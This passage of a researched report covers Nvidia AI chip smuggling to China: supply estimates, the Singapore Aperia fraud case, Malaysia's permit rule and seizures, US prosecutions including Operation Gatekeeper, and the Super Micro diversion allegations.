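Huang conceded less about Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised his statement to Congress as a denial that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Inquisitr reported a weaker claim, that Nvidia had not found evidence of this and would "get to the bottom" of it. The Justice Department announced the new indictment a week after the House session.

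The admission confirms that smuggling happens, which the court cases had already made hard to dispute. It does little to narrow the estimates, because "some" chips could mean a thousand or a million. Nvidia could help more by publishing inventories of other large customers in Southeast Asia, like the one it made at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing those inventories with deliveries would directly measure how many chips are missing, so researchers would depend less on a guessed detection rate.

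### China's legal and domestic supply

To calculate what share of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips, researchers also need to estimate the rest of the supply. ChinaTalk provides the most detailed breakdown, which covers supply up to about the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | H100e (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
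| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented compute outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. Epoch AI works out Nvidia's Chinese sales from its accounts. China made up 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales when the A800 and H800 were on the market, and about 13% of its revenue in 2024, when it was selling the H20. Epoch AI estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. The H20s cost almost $18 billion but equal only about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), because each can do about 15% as much arithmetic as an H200.

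Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies. The next largest supplier, Alibaba's chip unit, accounts for about 70,000. These figures assume the chips perform as advertised, and Zakaria doubts that they always do. Some of the chips are also only partly domestic. Researchers who took apart a 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's separate study of Huawei.

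The one-third share comes from these totals. Epoch AI describes 300,000 H100e as about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those two sources. Adding 660,000 smuggled gives 1.86 million, of which 35% was smuggled. Using ChinaTalk's larger total for legal and domestic chips, 1.36 million, gives 33%. With the 1.2 million figure, the 90% interval for smuggled chips gives a share of 19% to 57%. At the high end, smugglers would have brought in more computing power than China had bought legally or made itself.

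Including the 1 million H100e that Chinese companies are thought to rent in foreign data centres would lower smuggled chips' share of China's computing power to a little over a fifth. The rented figure is the least certain in the breakdown. Zakaria based it on reports about particular data centres, mainly in Southeast Asia, then scaled the result up to allow for undiscovered ones.

The smuggled share also depends on the unit, because H100e doesn't account for memory speed. When a chip is answering users' requests, how fast it reads its memory often matters more than how fast it does arithmetic. The H20 has fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for this work. If each H20 counted as one H100, legal and domestic supply would rise to about 2.5 million H100e and the smuggled share would fall to 21%. This overcorrects somewhat, because the smuggled chips include H200s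 and Blackwells, which also have faster memory than an H100. Still, smuggled chips probably matter less for running models in China than the headline estimate of one third suggests.

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%, and between 1% and 30% of the capacity for running models, with a median of 6%. These are shares of one year's new supply, so they are not directly comparable with the estimate of a third of the whole stock.

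There are two checks on China's total, and neither is strong. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked backwards from demand, estimating that Chinese AI services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Installed chips are busy only about 55% of the time, so that requires about 431,000, and a training cluster raises the minimum to around 558,000. After allowances for idle and reserve chips, among other things, Corvino arrived at about 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's total including rented compute. The match is weak evidence because the allowances multiply the minimum by five.

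The other check comes from a speech on a Chinese government website, cited by a reader in a comment under Zakaria's article. The speech reportedly put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100e, because an H100 performs about one petaflop at that precision. That is fairly close to the American estimates of 1.8 or 1.9 million for chips inside China. If they are 8-bit operations, the figure equals only about 0.8 million H100e. It is also unclear whether officials counted smuggled chips.

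### Supply in 2026

All of these smuggling estimates stop at the end of 2025, but there are better figures for Chinese production in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These would add about 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million from Nvidia worldwide. About a third of Huawei's chips would use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled, so smuggling also supports part of China's chip production.

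Licensed imports have not become the large new source of chips that seemed likely after the H200 policy of January 2026. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left such sales out of its forecast, as Caixin reported in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). It is unclear how many Nvidia had delivered by then.

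It is unclear whether smuggling is rising or falling in 2026. Prosecutors have disrupted some of the largest known operations, and resale prices have risen steeply, which could mean that fewer chips are getting through. But growing demand could also have raised prices, even if as many chips are arriving as before.

As a rough projection, adding Huawei's 880,000 H100e to the earlier 1.2 million gives a legal and domestic stock of about 2.1 million H100e, excluding H200s and the output of other Chinese makers. If smugglers brought in another 480,000 H100e in 2026, as in 2025, smuggled chips would still make up about 35% of the total stock at the end of the year. If they brought in half as much, the share would be 30%. Even if smuggling had stopped on 1 January, the smuggled chips already in China would make up 24%.

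## What have Singapore and Malaysia done about chips passing through them?

Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers that allegedly went to buyers the suppliers did not know about. Malaysia requires a permit to send American AI chips out of or through the country. Neither government enforces US export law. As of mid-November 2026, no conviction had been reported in either country. The servers in Malaysia's two largest reported seizures held about 800 chips, roughly the number smuggled per day in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

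### Billing in Singapore, data centres in Malaysia

Singapore came under suspicion in January 2025, after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a free assistant that seemed to rival American ones. US investigators examined whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third parties in Singapore and elsewhere. At the time, 22% of Nvidia's quarterly billings went to Singapore, more than to any country except the United States (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*).

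But few of these goods were delivered to Singapore. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that he said the rest of what Nvidia billed to Singapore involved no shipment into the country. Multinational companies often pay for equipment through a regional office and have it delivered elsewhere.

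The minister's figure shows that few Nvidia chips stay in Singapore, but not where the goods ordered by Singapore companies ended up. A supplier that regularly bills companies in Singapore and ships to other countries will see nothing odd in one more such order, which helps pass-through companies.

Malaysia is a plausible destination for large orders because it has many data centres, especially in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports 117 approved data-centre projects.

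### Singapore's legal position

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It expects companies to take such controls into account, and it prosecutes those that use fraud to get around them. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry similarly called the country neutral on unilateral sanctions but advised companies to be aware of them, the state news agency Bernama (2025) reported.

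In Singapore, the offence is lying to the supplier, not shipping the servers to China. Suppose a trader buys used H100 servers from a local owner, makes no promises about their destination, and ships them to Shenzhen with accurate customs papers. The trader has broken US law but has not committed the fraud that Singapore prosecutors charge. A buyer who lies to Dell about who will use the servers can be guilty of that fraud even if the servers never leave Southeast Asia.

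### The Aperia case

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people (Singapore Police Force, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation*, 2025). The next day prosecutors charged Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and a Chinese national, Li Ming. In March they told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million (Jaiswal, *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports*, 2025). At about $270,000 per H100 server, that would buy roughly 1,400 servers, or 11,600 chips.

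Wei was chief executive of Aperia International, a Singapore technology company, and Woon was its head of sales. In April 2026 prosecutors also charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), published on 1 July, gives the fullest account of the allegations. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the three executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that a company in the Aperia group would be the end user of servers it was buying. Prosecutors do not accuse the suppliers or Nvidia of wrongdoing.

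Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that another company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was one of its employees. Police say he actually controlled it.

Wei also allegedly put about S$38 million ($29 million) of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million. Police have blocked its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

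In November 2026 Singapore prosecutors charged Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two alleged customers of Aperia International. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Shi Bingzhe, an officer of both companies, faces one charge for each transaction.

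| Defendant | Charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | Pleaded not guilty on 6 July 2026 |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | Had not indicated a plea by 6 July 2026 |
| Jenny Lim | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | Had not indicated a plea by 6 July 2026 |
| Li Ming | 2 of fraud, 3 others, including fraudulent trading | Had not indicated a plea by 6 July 2026 |
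| Three Aperia group companies | 8 of fraud in total | Contesting the charges |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud | Charged in July 2026 |
| Shi Bingzhe | 41 of money laundering | Next hearing on 4 January 2027 |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 6 and 35 of money laundering | Next hearing on 4 January 2027 |

Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual, and each money-laundering charge up to 10. Gao reports in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case* that Wei's lawyer called the charges "misconceived". The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies for 14 August 2026.

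### What prosecutors have to prove

To prove the fraud charges, prosecutors must show that the defendants dishonestly made a false statement to a supplier. They do not have to prove that any chip reached China or that anyone broke US law. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), home affairs minister K Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to get someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. Evidence that Dell would have refused the sale if it had known the real buyer would therefore help the prosecution.

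To prove that Aperia was not the end user, prosecutors need to show that someone else received the servers, and much of the evidence may be abroad. The supplier has a record of what the buyer promised, while Malaysian customs and data centres may know whether the servers arrived and left again. In March 2025 Shanmugam said Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information, and that the final form of the charges would depend on what it received. Singapore later complained that Washington had given it little help with the Super Micro records it wanted for a related investigation of Megaspeed.

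The November 2026 charges suggest how prosecutors could rely less on foreign records. If Aperia International sold 917 servers (about 7,300 chips) to two other companies, invoices and bank records in Singapore may be enough to show that it did not keep the servers, wherever they are now.

Proving dishonesty could be harder. Some of the March 2025 charges concern a promise that the servers would go only to authorised users, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. A buyer who meant to keep the servers and later changed its mind has broken a promise but may not have lied. That defence would be hard to maintain if Aperia resold servers 41 times in about nine months.

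Wei's lawyers have pointed to "regulatory flux" and the need to comply with several countries' rules (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). US rules did change repeatedly during this period, but uncertainty about whether a sale needed an American licence would not explain a false statement about who would use the servers.

The house money and the 917 servers are proceeds of crime only if Aperia obtained servers by fraud, so if the fraud case fails, the money-laundering charges will probably fail too.

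### Malaysia's permit rule and seizures

Malaysia initially played down its role. In March 2025 its trade minister said no finding linked the country to the Singapore case, according to Bernama's *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case*. Later that month, under pressure from Washington, the government was reportedly preparing to track Nvidia chips more closely. It also investigated reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia to develop AI, but found no evidence of illicit trade.

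In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The permit requirement falls under Malaysia's own Strategic Trade Act, so customs officers can seize a shipment without showing that anyone lied to a supplier or broke American law. The notice period gives officials time to check a declared shipment, but it does not help them find one that a smuggler has mislabelled.

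Customs officers have found at least two such shipments, both in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On 5 June 2026 they found 72 servers declared as "computer components", worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they found 30 more, worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Each October server was worth more than twice as much as a June one, so the October servers probably held newer chips.

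Officials said the October shipment had arrived from one Asian country and was going to another, but named neither. They linked at least five cases to the same syndicate, with seizures totaling more than 100 million ringgit, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The two airport seizures alone come to about 102 million ringgit, so the other cases were small unless the total is well above 100 million. In both airport cases, a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment was called in by customs to assist the investigation, but the reports mention no charges.

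Malaysia has disclosed even less about its other investigations. Police have been investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, but in November 2026 the home minister declined to say whether they had found any evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). That month the trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, of re-exporting chips, and it tightened its checks.

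On 19 November, deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin announced a review of whether chips imported into Malaysia had been re-exported and whether those shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review may find shipments that Malaysia cannot punish under the permit rule because they predate it. Aperia's alleged purchases and sales, for example, ended in February 2025, five months before the rule began.

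### Routes through other countries

Smugglers can use other countries, but there is little evidence that enforcement in Singapore and Malaysia has driven them there. US authorities suspect a company behind Thailand's national AI programme of helping to supply Chinese customers. But the US case involving allegedly invented Thai buyers includes an attempted order from October 2023, more than a year before Singapore's raids. Taiwan also suspected a smuggling route through Japan, according to a June 2026 headline in The Straits Times.

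It is also unclear whether the trade has left Malaysia. If customs officials are right about the syndicate, it tried the same airport again four months after losing 72 servers there. American prosecutors also continue to bring cases about the older routes, and in October 2026 they charged a man with sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). Such a case may concern shipments from months or years earlier, so it is weaker evidence of current routes than the airport seizures.

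### Washington's complaints and the effect on smuggling

In January 2025, US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter calling for strict licensing requirements for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. Shanmugam replied that Singapore had started its investigation without an American request and had brought serious charges. He also pointed out that the servers had gone from Singapore to a country other than China, and that each country along the route could enforce only its own laws.

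The charges are good evidence that Singapore is willing to act against fraud, but not that fraud law is enough. Shanmugam said in 2025 that Singapore's laws were adequate for its domestic situation, though he did not rule out changing them. Under those laws, Singapore has to catch someone in a lie and then get records from abroad, which is a slow way to stop servers that can reach China within days.

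The raids probably shut down one supply line. The alleged false statements and the sales to Superphi and NJ Global all ended in February 2025, the month of the raids. But even if all $390 million had been spent on H100 servers that reached China, the 11,600 chips would be only about 2.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling grew by two-thirds in 2025, so other suppliers seem to have more than replaced any chips lost to the raids.

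Malaysia's permit rule is better suited to stopping chips in transit, and the airport seizures show that it can work. But the seizures are very small compared with the estimated trade, and the syndicate's return suggests that its first loss did not deter it.

In November 2026 the US government imposed its own licence requirement on chips sent to both countries, evidently because it considered these efforts insufficient. The prospect of new controls had already affected Malaysia's data-centre industry. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) quoted bankers as saying that about half of all financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the Malaysian government has asked the US to clarify the licensing rules and what services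 data centres may provide to third parties. Malaysia now has a much stronger commercial reason to stop smuggling, because its data centres need American licences to keep buying advanced chips.

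## Whom has the US Justice Department prosecuted, and with what result?

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department publicly charged at least 13 people in five cases, not counting the Super Micro case, with smuggling or trying to smuggle AI chips to China. At least two of the 13 have pleaded guilty. The only known prison sentence is a year and a day, on charges that carry up to 20 years. Even if every chip these people allegedly shipped had reached China, the total would equal less than two weeks of smuggling at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025.

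### The charges and what prosecutors must prove

The main charge comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which makes it a crime to wilfully export a controlled item without the required licence, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Prosecutors often add a charge of smuggling goods out of the United States, which carries up to 10 years in prison. The smuggling law also covers people who buy, sell, hide or move goods before export, knowing that someone means to export them illegally, so it can apply to a warehouse worker who never deals with a foreign buyer. Money laundering carries up to 20 years. Bringing money into the United States to pay for smuggling can count as laundering even if the money was earned legally, so each payment from a Chinese buyer could be an offence. Conspiracy to defraud the United States,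 which carries up to five years, covers agreements to obstruct a government agency by deceit, such as by misleading export inspectors.

Wilfulness is usually the hardest element to prove. In *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that people act wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which law it breaks. Appeals courts have applied the same standard to export cases. A trader can therefore be guilty without understanding the technical limits in the chip rules. But a trader who honestly believed that a shipment needed no licence has not committed the crime, even if the mistake was careless.

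"Knowing" is a lower standard than "wilful", and usually means that the defendant was aware of the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. In practice the same evidence tends to prove both knowledge and wilfulness, because people who believe a sale is legal seldom forge its paperwork. Prosecutors in these cases rely heavily on false labels, invented customers and private messages.

The crime in a conspiracy charge is the agreement, so prosecutors do not need to prove that any chips were shipped. They can even charge people whose orders the seller refused.

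### The cases of 2025 and 2026

| Case and date made public | Defendants | Chips | Value | Alleged route | How it came to light | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | H100s and other GPUs | Tens of millions of dollars | California, then Singapore and Malaysia | First lead unclear; evidence from trade records and phones | One defendant probably sentenced to a year and a day in June 2026 |
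| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | 400 A100s shipped; 10 H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | About $4 million | Malaysia and Thailand | First lead unclear; agents stopped two shipments | One guilty plea, reported 8 December 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Alan Hsu, Hao Global, Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | About 7,000 H100s and H200s, including attempts | At least $160 million | Singapore and Hong Kong; later Canada | Detained shipment, then a tip | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
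| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | $170 million for the first 750 | Thailand | First lead unclear; seller could not verify the buyer | Charged; no sentence known |
| EarthMade Computer, October 2026 | Greg Lui | Servers, number not stated | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | First lead unclear | Arrested 1 October 2026 |

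Geng and Yang founded ALX Solutions shortly after the first chip controls took effect and ran it from El Monte, near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, but none from the supposed recipients. A US official found that the Singapore customer on a $28.4 million invoice did not exist at the stated address, according to Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*.

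Investigators say they found messages on the two defendants' phones about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade US export law. These messages are the stronger evidence of what the defendants knew about the law, because the mismatched payments and missing customer suggest diversion but don't show what the defendants knew.

In the Florida case, the alleged front was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled a property deal. According to Fortune (2025), the defendants allegedly found customers in China before ordering chips through Janford and another American company. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics business in Alabama. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) puts the payments from China at more than $3.89 million.

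A Tampa man who used the fake real-estate office has pleaded guilty to export violations, Axelbank reported in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (2026). The description best fits Ho, who allegedly owned and controlled Janford with Li, a Californian. The maximum terms on Ho's 18 counts add up to 330 years, but that total is a poor guide to the likely sentence because judges usually let terms for related counts run at the same time and seldom impose the maximum.

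Three men, Zheng, Kelly and English, allegedly invented buyers in Thailand. English allegedly certified the end user for both orders, in October 2023 and April 2024. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* reports that the defendants texted about "fake" corporate niceties, the chips' value in China and whom else to recruit. Zheng was held without bail after his arrest in March 2026.

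Lui's case is the largest of the five by value. Prosecutors allege that he bought restricted servers through EarthMade, his computer company near Los Angeles, and supplied false documents about their destination. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024 (Kovar 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). In one alleged deal, 27 servers worth $7.6 million went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China. At that price, about $281,000 each, the alleged $300 million total would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips.

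An FBI official says in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) that Lui allegedly sold the hardware to the Chinese government. If prosecutors prove that, it will be much better evidence of state purchasing than the small university contracts. The example of the 27 servers says only that the buyer was based in China, so the buyer could equally be a private company.

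### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper investigated a network that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States. It is the best documented of the five cases because a plea agreement and two criminal complaints describe the scheme from different sides. The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from these documents.

Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, used a shell company called Hao Global to buy chips from Lenovo. His first order, the 60 baseboards described earlier, reached Hong Kong without trouble in late 2024. The next buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that appears to belong to a larger firm in Shenzhen. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s.

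Hsu told Lenovo that these chips were for an AI company in Thailand, which at the time could usually buy them without a US licence. In February he tried to export the first 32 baseboards through Atlanta, but BIS agents detained the shipment. Each baseboard held eight chips, so the shipment contained 256, about a tenth of the order.

After the detention, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly opened the boxes and covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels reading "SANDKYAN", a made-up brand. Prosecutors say Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who ran an IT services business, directed this work through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. Investigators found five shipments that had gone through the warehouses. The smugglers allegedly declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China.

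Some of the relabelled chips came from Lenovo, so Hao Global seems to have kept receiving Lenovo goods after the Atlanta detention. It is unclear whether Lenovo knew about the detention, and investigators may not have wanted to alert anyone. Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances, and that it has fully cooperated with the authorities. Other goods at the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts, so closing Hsu's account would not have cut off the whole supply.

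In early May 2025 someone told agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in the New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent two days later, and soon afterwards agents quietly removed all the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them. On 20 May a person connected to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips, but wanted to inspect them first.

Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised the inspection. On 27 May his team went to what was in fact a BIS warehouse, opened the "SANDKYAN" boxes and compared the contents with photographs of the original Nvidia labels, while agents watched on surveillance cameras. An associate then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. The next day the smugglers returned with three lorries for the chips, and BIS agents formally detained the goods.

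Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department kept the pleas secret until 8 December, the same day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas.

As of March 2026, Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston. Gong is charged with conspiracy to smuggle, which carries up to 10 years, and Yuan with conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20. If prosecutors can link Gong to the false labels, he will struggle to argue that he thought the exports were legal. The case against Yuan depends more on what he knew, because his team inspected chips that the government already held. The US Department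 of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* alleges that he agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China and discussed a cover story to get detained goods released.

Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026 and faced up to 10 years in prison. It is unclear whether the hearing went ahead. Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice what the offence earned, but a shell company may have no money left to pay it. At sentencing, a defence lawyer could point out that the US government now lets Nvidia sell the same H200 model to China, though that would not make Hsu's unlicensed exports lawful.

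It is also uncertain how many of the roughly 7,000 chips reached China. CyberScoop describes the $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses, but the Justice Department's figure includes attempted exports, and The Wire China reports only that Hsu initially agreed to buy that amount. Agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash.

### The share of smuggling the cases cover

A generous count of the chips in the five cases comes to about 17,000 H100e. This includes all 7,000 chips from Operation Gatekeeper and roughly 8,500 for Lui. It assumes about 1,500 for ALX, which is what $50 million would buy at the price of Lui's servers. The 400 A100s from the Janford case add only 126 H100e. The case against Zheng and his alleged partners adds nothing, because they never received any servers.

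That is about 2.6% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025, although some of the shipments took place before 2024. The Super Micro allegations involve about eight times as much computing power.

The small share may partly reflect where prosecutors can get evidence. In all five cases the defendants bought or tried to buy from American suppliers, or shipped goods from the United States, so they left invoices, bank transfers and export declarations that American investigators could get. A company in Malaysia that buys servers assembled in Taiwan leaves far fewer such records in the United States. The policy analyst Lennart Heim told The Wire China that Operation Gatekeeper was striking because the chips went directly through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. If a network could operate there for eight months, similar ones in other countries could probably last longer.

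There may also be cases that are not yet public. Hsu's arrest in May 2025 stayed secret for about seven months, and other defendants may be cooperating under seal now.

### Delays, tips and buyers in China

Agents arrested Hsu about seven months after the scheme began, much sooner than in the other cases. Prosecutors charged the Janford defendants 26 months after the alleged conspiracy started, Zheng's group after 29 months and the owners of ALX after 34. Lui was indicted in September 2026 over alleged shipments in 2023 and 2024. By then, a server that reached China in early 2024 could have been running for more than two years, and a conviction would not recover it.

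Operation Gatekeeper moved faster because agents acted on a detained shipment and a tip while the smugglers were still operating. It is the only one of the five cases known to have involved a tip. Law enforcement also stopped shipments in the Janford case. In Zheng's case the seller blocked the orders, though it is unclear whether the seller also reported them. The ALX evidence came from trade records, an address check and seized phones. The conversation with a Malaysian official in Lui's case suggests American investigators had some help from abroad.

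None of the 13 people charged in these cases is known to be a fugitive, mainly because prosecutors charged people they could reach. All 13 were arrested or surrendered in the United States, and none is a buyer in China. Three representatives of Fortune Global and its apparent parent were in the group chat about recovering the detained chips, but none of the publicly charged defendants is from either company. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so charging buyers there would usually achieve little unless they travelled abroad. Prosecutors did charge people abroad in the Super Micro case, and one of the original three defendants was a fugitive when the indictment became public.

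The only known sentence is also short. On 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The court district and the offence match the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang. Federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only on terms longer than a year, so the extra day could reduce the time served to about ten months.

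A single prison sentence is weak evidence of what later defendants will get. This one may reflect a minor role or help given to prosecutors, and Hsu admitted to a much larger scheme than a typical small trader's. But a would-be smuggler who looks up past punishments will find a term of about one year, far below the 20-year maximum that the Justice Department cited when it announced the ALX arrests.

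## What is alleged in the Super Micro and Megaspeed case?

US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro conspired to send restricted servers to China through a company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. This is the largest AI chip smuggling case so far. As of 8 December 2026, one of the four people charged has pleaded guilty, another is awaiting trial and two are fugitives. Prosecutors now also allege that the conspirators worked partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and for customers with ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Super Micro or Nvidia.

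### The Southeast Asian buyer

A Manhattan grand jury indicted Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun on 17 March 2026, and the court made the indictment public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a director and senior vice president. Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Fortune (2026) and other outlets identified it as Super Micro.

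The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

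Company-1 bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which implies a price of roughly $250,000 a server. At that price, the alleged shipments would amount to about 2,000 servers in roughly three weeks, or around 100 a day. This was just after the US government blocked sales of the H20, when the Chinese resale market was also unusually busy.

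The defendants allegedly deceived Super Micro as well as the government. Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers, and prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives gave it false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Customer checks are much weaker if one of the seller's senior executives is helping the customer, because the executive knows what the compliance team will ask and which answers will satisfy it.

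### Dummy servers

Prosecutors say Company-1's real servers had already gone to China before anyone came to inspect them. The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines, and used some of them for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and again for an inspection by the Commerce Department. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the Commerce Department inspection to December 2025.

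Before the government inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. Sun then allegedly lied to the Commerce officer who came to see the servers.

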